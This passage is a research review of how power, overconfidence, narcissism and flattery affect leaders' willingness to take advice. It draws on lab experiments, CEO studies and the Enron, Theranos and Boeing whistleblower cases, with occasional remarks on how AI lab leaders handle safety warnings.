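De Wit and colleagues surveyed 49 supervisors and found no overall link between how powerful the supervisors felt and how much advice they took. Those who felt more powerful took less advice if they saw power mainly as an opportunity (coefficient −0.50), but not if they saw it mainly as a responsibility (0.01). The lack of an overall link does not contradict See and colleagues, because a survey this small could easily miss an association as weak as the −0.12 that they reported. The difference between the two groups also needs confirming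 because the sample was so small.

Less skilled supervisors might also feel more burdened by the job and need more help, which would produce the same pattern. De Wit and colleagues surveyed another 36 supervisors and found no relation between their skill and how they saw their power, but the supervisors rated their own skill.

The second study was an experiment with managers and other people who held power at work in Chile and the Netherlands, 199 of them after exclusions. They estimated the price of a luxury holiday, some office furniture and a business degree. Some then recalled a time at work when their power had felt like a responsibility, others recalled a time when it had felt like an opportunity, and a control group recalled their last working day. They then saw an accurate estimate, supposedly from an expert, and could revise their own.

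Those who had recalled responsibility moved further towards the expert than those who had recalled opportunity (*d* = 0.43). They also moved further than the control group, but that difference was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.28, p = 0.088). This study again relies on an essay about power, so the doubts about priming apply. It still improves on the earlier experiments, because everyone in it actually held power over other people and recalled using it at work.

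In the third study, De Wit and colleagues dropped the essay and told 75 volunteers, mostly students, that they had earned the role of team captain. Each captain had an adviser who was secretly working for the researchers. The researchers told some captains that they had the opportunity to make the final decisions and divide a possible €25 bonus, and others that they were responsible for doing so. They told a control group only that the captain makes the final decision. Captains told they were responsible took more of the adviser's accurate advice than those told they had an opportunity (*d* = 0.66), and more than the control group (*d* = 1.00).

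In this study the adviser appeared on video and gave detailed reasons for each estimate, so it models an engineer explaining a safety concern better than the earlier experiments did. The wording of the role changed captains' ratings of their own power only slightly, from 4.26 to 4.64 on a seven-point scale, so the large change in their behaviour is surprising. Each group had only about 24 people, so the true effect on behaviour may well be smaller than the study found.

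Captains in the responsibility group also rated the advice as more valuable, but they were no less confident in their estimates and no less competitive. This suggests that a leader can start listening more without first becoming less confident. It doesn't refute the earlier explanations, confidence and competition, because everyone in the experiment had high power and only the description of that power varied. But the captains rated the advice after deciding whether to use it, so they may have been justifying that decision.

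De Wit and colleagues infer that powerful people see their power as an opportunity by default, because the control and opportunity groups behaved similarly. This inference is weak because small groups often look alike even when they differ. Neither of the two experiments had a low-power group, so they can't show that power reduces advice-taking.

### Attention to others and accountability

*A matter of focus* (Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested a very small intervention to make powerful people feel more responsible for others. In the first experiment, 76 students wrote about a happy event, such as passing a test or moving to another city, in either their own life or someone else's. They then played the organiser of a sports event, whose decisions would affect the athletes. Those who wrote about someone else felt more responsible for others (6.99 against 6.36 on a nine-point scale),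 but saw no fewer opportunities in the role.

In the second experiment, 85 students did the same writing task and then played either a manager or an assistant. Managers felt more responsible than assistants after writing about someone else (6.57 against 5.13), but the two groups did not differ significantly after writing about themselves. A third experiment added a group who took another person's perspective. Scholl and colleagues conclude that attending to someone else raised powerful people's sense of responsibility more than taking that person's perspective did. They had expected this because people who imagine themselves in someone else's position tend to start from their own views.

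Scholl and colleagues measured feelings in a role-play, not what anyone did with advice. Combining their results with De Wit and colleagues' suggests that leaders who attend to others will feel responsible and so take more advice, but no single experiment tested that whole chain. The same five researchers wrote both papers, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

Other experiments suggest that power does not always make people inattentive. Scholl and colleagues cite work by Overbeck and Park (2001) and by Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) in which powerful people did attend to others. They also cite a 2006 study by Overbeck and Park in which powerful people treated others more considerately when told to look after others' well-being than when told to raise performance. This fits the idea that power helps people concentrate on whatever goal they have. Two equally powerful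 chief executives might therefore respond very differently to the same warning if one's goal is a launch date and the other's is a safe launch.

The effect may also depend on the kind of power. Kim and May hypothesise that power over others makes people less likely to seek advice, because giving orders leads them to overestimate their own knowledge. They expect the power to resist influence to make people more likely to seek advice, because they can ask for it without losing control of the decision. If so, a founder whom nobody can remove might consult more freely than a chief executive who fears the board.

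There is much less evidence on accountability. Keltner and colleagues predicted in 2003 that power would affect people less if they had to account for their decisions, but the main experiments on power and advice did not vary accountability. De Wit and colleagues, for example, did not tell participants whether their advisers would find out if the advice was followed. Lab leaders usually can't keep such decisions private, because staff can see whether a launch went ahead.

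Being observed could also make a leader take less advice. *Individuals Adjust Their Degree of Advice Taking to Impress Others* (2026), based mainly on simulated job interviews, presents advice-taking as partly a way to manage impressions. On this account, people who follow advice seem warmer and people who reject it seem more competent. A chief executive who answers to investors may therefore reject a warning to look decisive, while one who will have to explain an accident to a regulator may accept it.

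### How well each claim has held up

There appears to be no meta-analysis of power's effect on advice-taking, and no preregistered test of that effect on the scale of Many Labs 3. (In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plan before collecting data, which stops them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.) The nearest substitute is Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis of advice-taking in general.

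The table ranks the claims from best to worst supported. Claims that nobody has tested properly come above those that failed a test.

| Claim | Main evidence | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most people give advice less than half the weight | Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets | Strong, but not about power |
| Feeling powerful makes people discount advice more | See and colleagues and Tost and colleagues found it separately, with very different effect sizes | Fairly good on direction, poor on size |
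| Powerful people take more advice if they see power as a responsibility | De Wit and colleagues found it in three small studies, two of them with people who held power at work | Promising, but from one team |
| Power reduces advice-taking by raising confidence | See and colleagues found that confidence accounted for part of the effect | Partly supported |
| Powerful people discount experts as much as novices | Tost and colleagues found it in two experiments with students | Plausible, needs independent repeats |
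| Leaders who feel powerful talk more and learn less from their teams | Tost and colleagues found it with small numbers of teams | Plausible, needs independent repeats |
| People with more power at work take less advice | See and colleagues found a slight link among 208 people, and De Wit and colleagues no overall link among 49 | Weak |
| Attending to others makes powerful people feel responsible | Scholl and colleagues found it in small role-plays | Tentative, and no test of advice-taking |
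| Accountability makes powerful people take more advice | Keltner and colleagues predicted a weaker effect of power | Largely untested |
| Power makes people draw the E from their own viewpoint | Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk found no clear effect | Not confirmed, though a modest effect is possible |
| Power makes people misjudge how a remark will sound to others | Ebersole and colleagues found almost no effect among 2,969 people | Failed |

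## Research on overconfident and powerful chief executives, 1986–2026

Few chief executives will take psychological tests, so management researchers have relied mostly on signs they can see from outside, such as takeover bids, share dealings and photographs in annual reports. They have used these signs to study four things that people often confuse.

| | What it is | Outside signs of it |
|---|---|---|
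| Overconfidence | A belief that one's judgment or prospects are better than they are | Keeping stock options too long, issuing forecasts that prove too high |
| Narcissism | A lasting trait, which combines an inflated view of oneself with a need for others to confirm it | Large photographs in annual reports, frequent use of "I" in interviews |
| Hubris | A state of exaggerated self-confidence, said to grow with power, success and praise | Good recent results, praise in the press |
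| Structural power | Control that comes from votes, tenure or offices | Being a founder, holding several titles, being the only executive on the board |

A chief executive can have any of these without the others. A cautious founder, for instance, may control every vote. Narcissism, hubris and structural power also change at different speeds. Narcissistic chief executives were probably narcissistic as junior managers, while hubris is more likely to develop in office, and structural power can disappear in one board meeting. Researchers don't all use the same definitions. *The Origin of Failure* (2017), for example, describes hubris as overconfidence mixed with excessive pride, without mentioning power.

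### Takeovers and hubris

Much of this research concerns takeovers, because they are large decisions with a public price. The buyer usually has to pay a premium above the company's stock market value. In *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, Roll (1986) proposed that many buyers pay this premium because they have overestimated what the company is worth. Everyone who values a company makes some error. People whose estimates fall below the market price don't bid, so bids come disproportionately from people who guessed too high. A buyer who understood this would distrust a high estimate. Roll blamed "the overbearing presumption of bidders that their valuations are correct" (quoted in *Acquisition Premia*).

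Roll's reasoning about bidders also applies to safety. If a company tests many products and releases those that look safe, some will look safe only because the tests missed something. A leader who accepts each favourable result without allowing for this makes the same mistake as the bidders.

Hayward and Hambrick tested the hubris hypothesis in 1997 on 106 large acquisitions. They used three signs of hubris: good recent performance by the buying company, recent media praise for its chief executive, and a measure of the chief executive's self-importance. Each was associated with a higher acquisition premium. The association was stronger when the chief executive also chaired the board and when many directors were company insiders. On average the buyers' shareholders lost money, and they lost more when the signs of hubris were stronger.

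None of these signs directly measures a chief executive's state of mind. A company that has done well has more cash to spend, and its managers may have good reason to trust themselves. Press praise may also cause anxiety rather than pride. *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2015) calls celebrity a double-edged sword for chief executives and warns newly famous ones about its pressures. A chief executive who overpays for a company may therefore be trying to live up to a reputation they don't quite believe in. Terrance Odean, a finance professor at Berkeley, told *CFO* magazine that researchers would love to interview chief executives before their deals. Without such interviews, Odean considered the evidence for hubris circumstantial but strong.

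### Executives who bet on their own companies

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate inferred chief executives' beliefs from how they handled their own money. Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, usually for ten years. If the fixed price is $100 and the shares trade at $140, the executive can make $40 a share at once. Executives' jobs and reputations already depend on the company, and they can't sell the options. A cautious executive would therefore take the profit fairly early and invest it elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate treat those who keep a very profitable option until its last year as overconfident, because they have repeatedly bet that the shares will keep rising.

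In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, an early version of their 2008 article, Malmendier and Tate (2004) applied this test to large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Overconfident chief executives had about a 14% chance of completing a takeover in a given year, against 9% for other chief executives, an odds ratio of 1.68. The ratio rose to 2.53 in comparisons between different chief executives of the same company, so frequent buying by some companies doesn't fully explain the result. Share prices also reacted worse to bids by overconfident executives.

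On average, these executives would have made more money by exercising their options earlier, which is evidence against the most obvious alternative explanation, that they had inside knowledge that the shares would rise. Others may have kept their options because they enjoy risk or worried that cashing in would alarm investors. Malmendier and Tate argue that no alternative explains both the late exercise and the extra takeovers. They got similar results when they compared how often the business press called each chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" with how often it used words such as "cautious" or "steady", though journalists may call people confident because they make bold takeovers.

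Malmendier and Tate use a model to show that overconfidence doesn't always lead to bold action. Suppose a company is worth $100 million but its chief executive thinks it is worth $120 million. It could buy another company for that company's market value of $20 million. The merger would destroy $2 million of value, but the chief executive expects it to create $3 million.

If the company has $20 million in cash, the chief executive goes ahead with the deal. If it has to pay in shares, the merged company is really worth $118 million, so the sellers will want 17% of it. The chief executive thinks the merged company is worth $143 million, so giving up this stake looks like paying $24.2 million for something worth $20 million. The apparent overpayment of $4.2 million exceeds the expected gain, so the chief executive abandons the deal. An outsider who saw only that decision might think the chief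 executive was prudent.

Overconfident executives believe they are serving the shareholders, so paying them in shares won't restrain them. Malmendier and Tate therefore conclude that an independent board matters more. Later researchers found that overconfidence increased takeovers less at companies with fairly small boards made up mainly of outsiders. Similarly, telling an overconfident lab leader that an accident would ruin the company may not help, because the leader already wants to avoid an accident and doesn't expect one.

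In *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), Malmendier and Tate also reviewed ten years of such research and updated some of their own. They confirmed that overconfident chief executives tie investment more closely to their companies' available cash, but called the effect modest. They also found that the options measure is noisy. Two databases that should have identified the same executives as overconfident produced results with a correlation of only 0.56. Both put the overconfident share at around 40%, compared with about 20% in the older data, perhaps because companies had begun to pay more in options, which gave executives more chances to hold them too long.

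The review also describes a more direct test, in which Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed American finance chiefs for ten years. The researchers asked them for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's future return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. This is good evidence that senior executives overestimate the accuracy of their forecasts, but the finance chiefs had no power over the market they were forecasting.

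### Narcissism

Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) treat narcissists as people who have very inflated views of themselves and want others to keep confirming them. Their article, *It's all about me*, covers 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They measured narcissism without questionnaires, by how prominent the chief executive was in the annual report's photographs and in press releases, how often he or she used words such as "I" and "me" in interviews, and how far his or her pay exceeded that of the next-best-paid executive.

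The more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies' results were more extreme and fluctuated more. But on average, their companies did no better than others. AMA, an American management association, quotes the conference version of the paper on this point: "The results were null."

These measures may also reflect other things. A publicity department may choose the photograph, and a company may feature its founder because that helps sell computers. A large pay gap may reflect the chief executive's structural power over the board, or unusual ability. Combining four signs helps because an accident that affects one is unlikely to affect the others, but power could affect three of the four.

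*Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge et al., 2024), a paper on chief executives and their top management teams, adopts a definition of narcissism that includes "a grandiose yet fragile sense of self and entitlement". If narcissists' self-regard is fragile, they may ignore criticism because it hurts rather than because they are sure it is wrong.

### Powerful chief executives and variable results

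Unlike the studies described so far, *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) used structural power as its main explanatory variable. It covered 336 of the largest American companies between 1992 and 1999. Chief executives counted as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only company executive on the board, or combined the main titles, for example by also being chairman and president.

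They expected a powerful chief executive to make a company's results more variable, because a group's decision is usually a compromise that averages out its members' errors. If four executives are each typically off by 10 points, and their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by 5. A group that has to agree will reject more bad projects than one person would, but it will also reject more good ones.

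To test this, Adams and colleagues estimated what each company's shares should have returned each month, given how the market moved, and measured how far the actual return was above or below that estimate. The average gap was 6.5 percentage points. It was about 1.2 points, or 18.5%, larger when a founder ran the company, and 4.6% larger when the chief executive was the only executive on the board. Combining titles had no clear effect by itself.

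The effects appeared mainly in industries where executives have a lot of discretion. In industries with tighter constraints, such as regulation and heavy capital costs, power made almost no difference to how much share returns varied. A chief executive's formal power may therefore matter little in industries where executives have few choices to make.

Companies with powerful chief executives had both the best and the worst results in the sample, and Adams and colleagues found no evidence that they did worse on average. Founders' companies had higher profits and market values relative to their assets. These findings fit better with the idea that power leaves more of the outcome to one person's judgment, good or bad, than with the idea that power simply corrupts judgment, which should lower average results.

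Adams and colleagues tested whether variable results lead to powerful chief executives, rather than the reverse, since a board might give its chief executive more control after a disaster or a triumph. They found that extreme returns tended to follow when a chief executive became the only executive on the board, but did not make that change more likely.

Adams and colleagues also used founders' deaths and the original number of founders to predict whether a founder was still in charge. A dead founder can't run the company, and the death is unlikely to have had much to do with how variable its results would be years later. With this method, they estimated an effect on variability about four times as large as before. Such a large jump is a reason for caution. Companies whose founders have died are mostly old, and even after adjusting for age, the method may still have picked up some other difference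 between old and young companies.

Hayward and Hambrick counted a high proportion of company insiders on the board as a sign of weak oversight, whereas Adams and colleagues see another insider as a possible rival who shares in decisions and knows the business. Both may be right, depending on whether the insider needs the chief executive's favour. Adams and colleagues found no link between the chief executive's role in choosing directors and how much a company's results varied. One explanation they suggest is that outside directors rely on the chief executive for information, so choosing different ones may not change who makes the decisions.

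Variable results may not trouble investors, who can own shares in many companies and let the gains offset the losses. Suppose one company earns $10 million every year, while another has an equal chance each year of earning $60 million or losing $40 million. Both earn $10 million a year on average. But if each bad year at the second company also does $100 million of damage to outsiders, they lose an average of $50 million a year, and none of that loss appears in the company's accounts. A power structure that does shareholders no harm on average can therefore still be bad for outsiders.

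That conclusion goes beyond what Adams and colleagues measured. They had no data on accidents, and a company with a highly variable share price can still make safe products. They also warn against designing rules for companies based on isolated extreme cases, a caution relevant to accounts of famous corporate failures.

Researchers also disagree about how much chief executives affect results. In a study of flattery, Park, Westphal and Stern cite estimates that chief executives account for 29% to 32% of the variation in American companies' profitability. According to Board Agenda (2021), Bris and Zargari estimate that chief executives account for only about 2% of the variation in stock returns, and warn that some methods credit chief executives with the effects of luck. The two figures measure different things. If investors already expect a chief executive to do well, the share price will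 reflect that, so even a very good one may add little to later returns. Still, the gap is wide enough that we should be careful about attributing any company's record to its leader's character.

### Flattery and false agreement

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) surveyed American chief executives, and other managers and directors who worked with them, about how often colleagues had exaggerated their admiration for the chief executive's ideas or had agreed with a view they did not fully share. The average colleague had paid an exaggerated compliment about the chief executive's insight 3.64 times in a year. Takeovers and share prices provide little evidence of what chief executives hear from their colleagues.

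Chief executives rated their own judgment and leadership against those of their peers, and their colleagues rated them on the same scale. Park et al. measured overconfidence as the difference between the two ratings. This assumes that the colleagues' ratings are accurate, but a chief executive who knows more than they do could deserve the higher rating.

Research has found that chief executives with high social standing, such as those with seats on prestigious boards and degrees from elite universities, received more flattery and agreement. Those who received more were more overconfident and less likely to change strategy when their company did badly. The poor results then tended to continue. *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012) reports that a chief executive who received a lot of flattery while the company underperformed was up to 64% more likely to lose the job.

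This offers a different explanation from the laboratory one, in which feeling powerful makes people surer of themselves. Colleagues hide their doubts because they want a powerful person's favour, and the powerful person reasonably concludes that they have few. A chief executive could therefore weigh every stated objection fairly and still go badly wrong. The chief executives did notice the compliments, since their own counts closely matched their colleagues' counts, but they could not easily tell how sincere the compliments were.

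Overconfidence may also lead to flattery, since colleagues learn what a vain boss likes to hear. Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the chief executives' prior overconfidence, the amount of flattery they had received in an earlier year, and their scores on Chatterjee and Hambrick's narcissism measure. The results held after these adjustments, which make the study stronger than most of the others. It is still a survey, though, and colleagues who flatter a chief executive may also be the ones who privately think least of his or her judgment.

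### Managers who doubt themselves

In 2014 Fast, Burris and Bartel reported that a lack of confidence can also make managers less open to advice. In a field study, managers who doubted that they could meet the demands of their role were less likely to ask employees for ideas, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, the researchers made some participants doubt their competence as managers. Those participants also sought less input, gave harsher evaluations of an employee who spoke up and were less inclined to act on the employee's suggestion. Fast and colleagues attribute this to defensiveness, because a suggestion for improvement can sound like a complaint about the person in charge.

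This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that confidence makes people stop listening. But it doesn't contradict See and colleagues' laboratory finding, because they measured how sure people were of their answers, while Fast and colleagues studied whether managers felt good enough for their job. A manager can be certain that a launch date is right and still worry about looking incompetent, and the worry may make it harder to give up the date. The setting matters too, because a stranger's estimate of how many coins are in a jar threatens nobody, whereas an employee who says the boss's plan is dangerous may do so in front of other staff.

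An overconfident leader might therefore reject a safety objection because it seems obviously wrong, while an insecure leader might reject the same objection because it might be right. The remedies would also differ, since an insecure leader might take a list of failed forecasts as an attack and stop asking for forecasts. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two apart, because an insecure leader has good reason to look certain.

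### Whether power changes people or attracts them

Sturm and Antonakis's objection that people who seek power may differ from others to begin with also applies to chief executives, and some evidence supports it. Banerjee and colleagues, cited in Malmendier and Tate's review, found that companies were more likely to promote overconfident senior executives to chief executive, and did so at times when boldness was likely to help. Other studies in the review link overconfidence with more successful innovation, particularly in competitive and innovative industries, so boards in those industries may be choosing overconfident chief executives knowingly.

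Narcissism may also help people become chief executives. Chatterjee and Hambrick note that it drives people to seek power and that self-esteem helps them advance, although extreme narcissists may alienate too many colleagues to reach the top. Founders appoint themselves, and starting a company that will probably fail takes unusual confidence. The public mainly sees the founders whose gambles paid off. These founders have heard many warnings that did not come true, and may have learned to discount the next one.

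In Malmendier and Tate's data, overconfident chief executives spread their takeovers evenly over their time in office. If holding power had made them steadily more overconfident, we would expect them to have attempted more takeovers the longer they stayed. Malmendier and Tate conclude that overconfidence is a stable characteristic of the person. But their measure classifies someone as overconfident for a whole term if they held a single option too long, so it can't detect changes from one year to the next. Power might also have changed these people before they became chief executives.

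On the other side, Park and colleagues followed the same chief executives for several years and found that those who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident, even after adjusting for earlier overconfidence. This is the best evidence in this section that something about the job changes the person who holds it, although everyone they followed was already a chief executive. The checks by Adams and colleagues also suggest that power has effects of its own, but they concern companies' results, not anyone's willingness to listen.

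Selection and change could easily both be at work. A board may pick a confident person, and years of agreement may then make that person more confident. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure how managers respond to advice before any of them is promoted, then measure the same managers again several years later, including those who were never promoted.

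## Warnings inside Enron, Theranos and Boeing, 2001–2019

After a corporate disaster, investigators can often find out what employees had told the chief executive beforehand, because they can demand emails and question witnesses under oath. Investigators used these powers at Enron, Theranos and Boeing, where employees had warned senior managers before the worst of the damage occurred.

### Enron

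Enron, an energy trader in Houston, was one of the largest companies in the United States when it collapsed in late 2001. That August Sherron Watkins, an accountant and one of its vice presidents, had written to its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals".

Her main concern was a group of entities called Raptors, which on paper insured Enron against falls in the value of its investments. But Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran the partnership that owned them, and they relied on Enron's own shares to pay any claims. They already owed Enron more than $700 million, a loss that Enron's shareholders would bear.

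Watkins worked for Fastow. In sworn testimony recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), she said she had not confronted him or the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, because she expected to lose her job and thought it would be fruitless. She had heard that a senior colleague had complained to Skilling without result. On the day Skilling's resignation became public, she wrote anonymously to Lay. Eight days later she met Lay, who had taken over as chief executive. He winced at a manager's remark she had quoted ("We're such a crooked company") and promised to look into her concerns.

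Watkins had asked Lay not to give the review to Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, because it had worked on the deals. Lay and Enron's general counsel chose the firm anyway because it knew the subject and could work quickly. The general counsel and the firm agreed that it would not question the accounting advice of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, or examine each deal in detail, even though Watkins's complaint was about the accounting. In a letter reprinted in *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002), the firm advised against a wider inquiry but warned that the deals' "bad cosmetics" might lead to bad publicity and lawsuits. A committee of Enron's board, whose findings the book also reprints, later called the result "largely predetermined" by the way Enron had set up the review.

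Lay had some reason to doubt Watkins. She admitted that two of her allegations rested on rumour, and the board's inquiry found that she had some facts wrong, though it thought her right about several of the most important problems. A prestigious auditor and a prestigious law firm had approved the deals, and one of Enron's lawyers asked her how she could be right when neither firm would risk its future by giving bad advice. If Lay was sincere, his mistake was to take advice from people who were judging their own work. Watkins thought that others had duped him and that he never grasped how serious the problem was. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2006, but he died before he could appeal, and a judge vacated the conviction.

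Enron didn't fire Watkins, although the head of human resources told her that Fastow wanted to. Two days after she met Lay, Jordan, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, advised Enron on how to handle her. In *Confidential Employee Matter* (2001), he noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers, but warned that a lawsuit could open Enron's accounts to its opponents. He recommended that nobody treat her adversely. Enron gave her the transfer she had asked for, and she still worked there when she testified. At the 2006 trial, a partner at the firm testified that it had found no evidence that Enron sought to retaliate (Graczyk, *Outside law firm probed complaints*). That may be true of the company, but it is hard to reconcile with what Watkins heard about Fastow.

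### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. She was both chief executive and chairman, and her shares carried extra votes. The SEC (2018), the US financial regulator, said in its complaint against her that she had "almost complete voting control".

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz were junior employees in Theranos's laboratory. Cheung testified at Holmes's trial in 2021 that a Theranos device had failed its quality checks for vitamin D, so the lab's rules barred her from using it for patients. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial* reports that the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, replied by email that the performance was "beyond unacceptable", while Holmes asked whether staff could run the sample on a conventional machine and how fast they could fix the problem. Despite these seemingly responsive replies, an employee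 then left out some of the data so that the device appeared to pass, and the lab used it for the patient's sample. Cheung said that staff often discarded data in this way.

When Cheung took her concerns to Balwani, he asked what made her think she was qualified to judge. According to MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial*, she testified that he also told her to process samples "without question" if she wanted to keep working there. In April 2014 Shultz emailed Holmes a detailed account of the lab's problems. He and Cheung also had dinner with his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. Cheung told George Shultz that what the company was telling him did not match what was happening there, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports. By then she had decided that complaining to Balwani was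 useless, and she resigned.

Holmes's lawyers replied that Cheung was an entry-level employee who had hardly dealt with Holmes. They also argued, according to KVIA, that the laboratory director, not the chief executive, decides whether tests are accurate. But a former laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, testified that he had raised concerns about the technology with Holmes in "frequent conversations". Fortune (2021) adds that his successor testified to working no more than ten hours for the company between November 2014 and the summer of 2015, so the director can't have been much of a safeguard during those months.

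Outsiders eventually stopped Theranos. Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories in 2015, and the agency's surprise inspection led Theranos to close its labs, according to The Irish Times' *Theranos whistleblower testifies she was alarmed by company's blood tests*. Shultz gave details to The Wall Street Journal. In 2018 Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its allegations, and gave up her voting control. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors. Shultz and Cheung started an organisation to promote ethics among entrepreneurs. KQED reports that Shultz's warnings had led to a long rift with his grandfather.

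### Boeing

No founder controls Boeing. Its shares are spread among many investors, and its board can dismiss the chief executive. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down as the pilots tried to raise it.

People inside Boeing had seen the danger. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, describes a test in which a Boeing pilot took about ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result "catastrophic". It also finds that Boeing rejected the idea of a warning light for MCAS, and that the plane's chief project engineer approved the system without fully understanding it. The Daily Beast's *Boeing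 Hid 'Catastrophic' 737 MAX Design Flaws That Killed Hundreds* reports that Boeing's chief design engineer told the committee he should have done more about the test pilots' warning.

Pierson (2019), a manager at the plant in Renton, Washington, where Boeing builds the 737, described a different problem to Congress in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*. In early 2018, during his last months there, late parts pushed the number of jobs behind schedule to more than ten times the normal level. Recorded defects rose by over 30%, and tired staff were working long overtime. Boeing still went ahead with a plan to raise production from 47 planes a month to 52.

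In June 2018 Pierson went over the heads of several managers and emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme. Pierson wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane" and recommended stopping the production line until staff could catch up. Campbell replied that safety and quality came before the schedule. When they met in July, Campbell said he couldn't stop the line. Pierson pointed out that the military had halted operations over less, and Campbell answered, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Campbell promised to have engineers check for safety risks, but Pierson believes Boeing never acted on his recommendations.

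Pierson retired voluntarily that August, so Boeing had little chance to punish him. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who passed the letter to Boeing's general counsel. Pierson had three calls with the company's lawyers and sent them two long emails. In February 2019 one of the lawyers replied that Boeing's data showed no sign of hidden defects. Pierson then wrote to the board, which had not answered when the second plane crashed 19 days later.

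It isn't clear that the state of the factory contributed to either crash. The House report mainly blames the design of MCAS and weak government oversight. The faulty sensor in the first crash was a refurbished part that a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted the day before. Pierson replies that the sensor it replaced, which came with the new plane, had also failed, and that nobody has explained why. The US accident investigators told him that his concerns were outside their role. Pierson may have been right about the factory's problems even if they didn't cause the crashes. Campbell could not have known whether the warning was right without the review Pierson had requested.

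### What Holmes's votes changed

Leaders don't need concentrated control to disregard a warning. Boeing had no dominant founder, but a production target and an ordinary chain of command were enough for its leaders to disregard one. Enron is another example, because Lay had no voting control comparable to Holmes's.

The three chief executives shared one kind of structural power, since each was also chairman when the warnings arrived. But many large American companies combined the two jobs, and Adams and colleagues found that combining them made no clear difference by itself to how much a company's results varied.

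Holmes's votes mattered more after she had rejected a warning. Enron's board eventually appointed a committee with its own lawyers and accountants, and Boeing's board removed Muilenburg in December 2019. Both boards acted far too late, but neither needed the chief executive's permission. A Theranos director whom Cheung had convinced could have argued with Holmes or resigned, but Holmes had enough votes to replace any director who opposed her. Her control may have made little difference if the directors believed her anyway, but once they stopped, only people outside the company could have overruled her.

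At Enron and Boeing, the chief executive heard the warning and handed it to lawyers. Lawyers are well placed to judge whether a company might lose a lawsuit, but they usually can't tell whether a factory is producing sound aircraft. At both companies, the lawyers also relied heavily on internal company material. A referral to the legal department suggests that an AI lab's chief executive has heard a safety objection, but not that anyone competent has evaluated it.

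These cases are an imperfect fit for the laboratory research on power. Volunteers who estimate the coins in a jar want to be right, but executives who are deceiving investors may already know that the warning is true, in which case they would learn nothing by listening more carefully. This limits what can be learned about advice-taking from Theranos and from Fastow's part in Enron. Boeing is a better model for a dispute at an AI lab, because its managers could sincerely disagree with Pierson about how dangerous the delays were.

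### Larger samples of whistleblowers

To see whether these stories are typical, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers for *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026). The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. In half of them, the whistleblower first reported the problem inside the organisation, and in the rest, they went straight to an outsider. By their last report, at least 83% had gone to an outsider.

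Beri and Baker don't report how often managers acted on the first complaint. The shift from internal to outside complaints suggests that many managers did not act, since employees have less reason to call a regulator once their employer fixes the problem. But the half who complained to outsiders first gave their managers no chance to respond. Doubt that anyone would act helped discourage the whistleblower in at least 40% of cases, as it had discouraged Watkins from approaching Skilling.

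Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in the sample suffered retaliation. The lower figure includes only clear cases, and the higher one adds those with too little information to tell. The most common forms were harassment, in 27% to 37% of cases, and unjust dismissal, in 20% to 30%. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half and helped those of at least 17%. Of the organisations, 43% were government bodies and most had more than 10,000 employees, so founders with special shares can't explain most of the retaliation.

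At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, but at least a third also bore a grudge. An employer can easily use a grudge to discredit a whistleblower, even though the warning may be correct.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at big American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of the detections, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Employees revealed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where the law often pays whistleblowers part of the money the government recovers. This suggests that many employees elsewhere know about wrongdoing but decide they would lose too much by reporting it.

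### Why disasters are a biased sample

All this evidence comes from wrongdoing or failures that became public, so, like the public record on AI labs, it leaves out most warnings that managers heeded. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only whistleblowers who succeeded in exposing something, and that it favours famous ones.

Studying only disasters can make leaders seem much less responsive to warnings than they are. Suppose employees raise 1,000 serious warnings and leaders act on 900 of them. Of the 100 they reject, 90 cause no disaster, because the warning was mistaken or the company was lucky, and ten end in disaster. Anyone who studies those ten disasters will find a rejected warning in each and may conclude that leaders never listen, even though these leaders acted on 90% of the warnings.

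The same problem affects any claim about founders. If dominant founders ran three of the ten companies that met with disaster, we would still need to know what share of comparable companies they run. If they run 5%, three in ten is alarming, but if they run 30%, it is what we would expect by chance.

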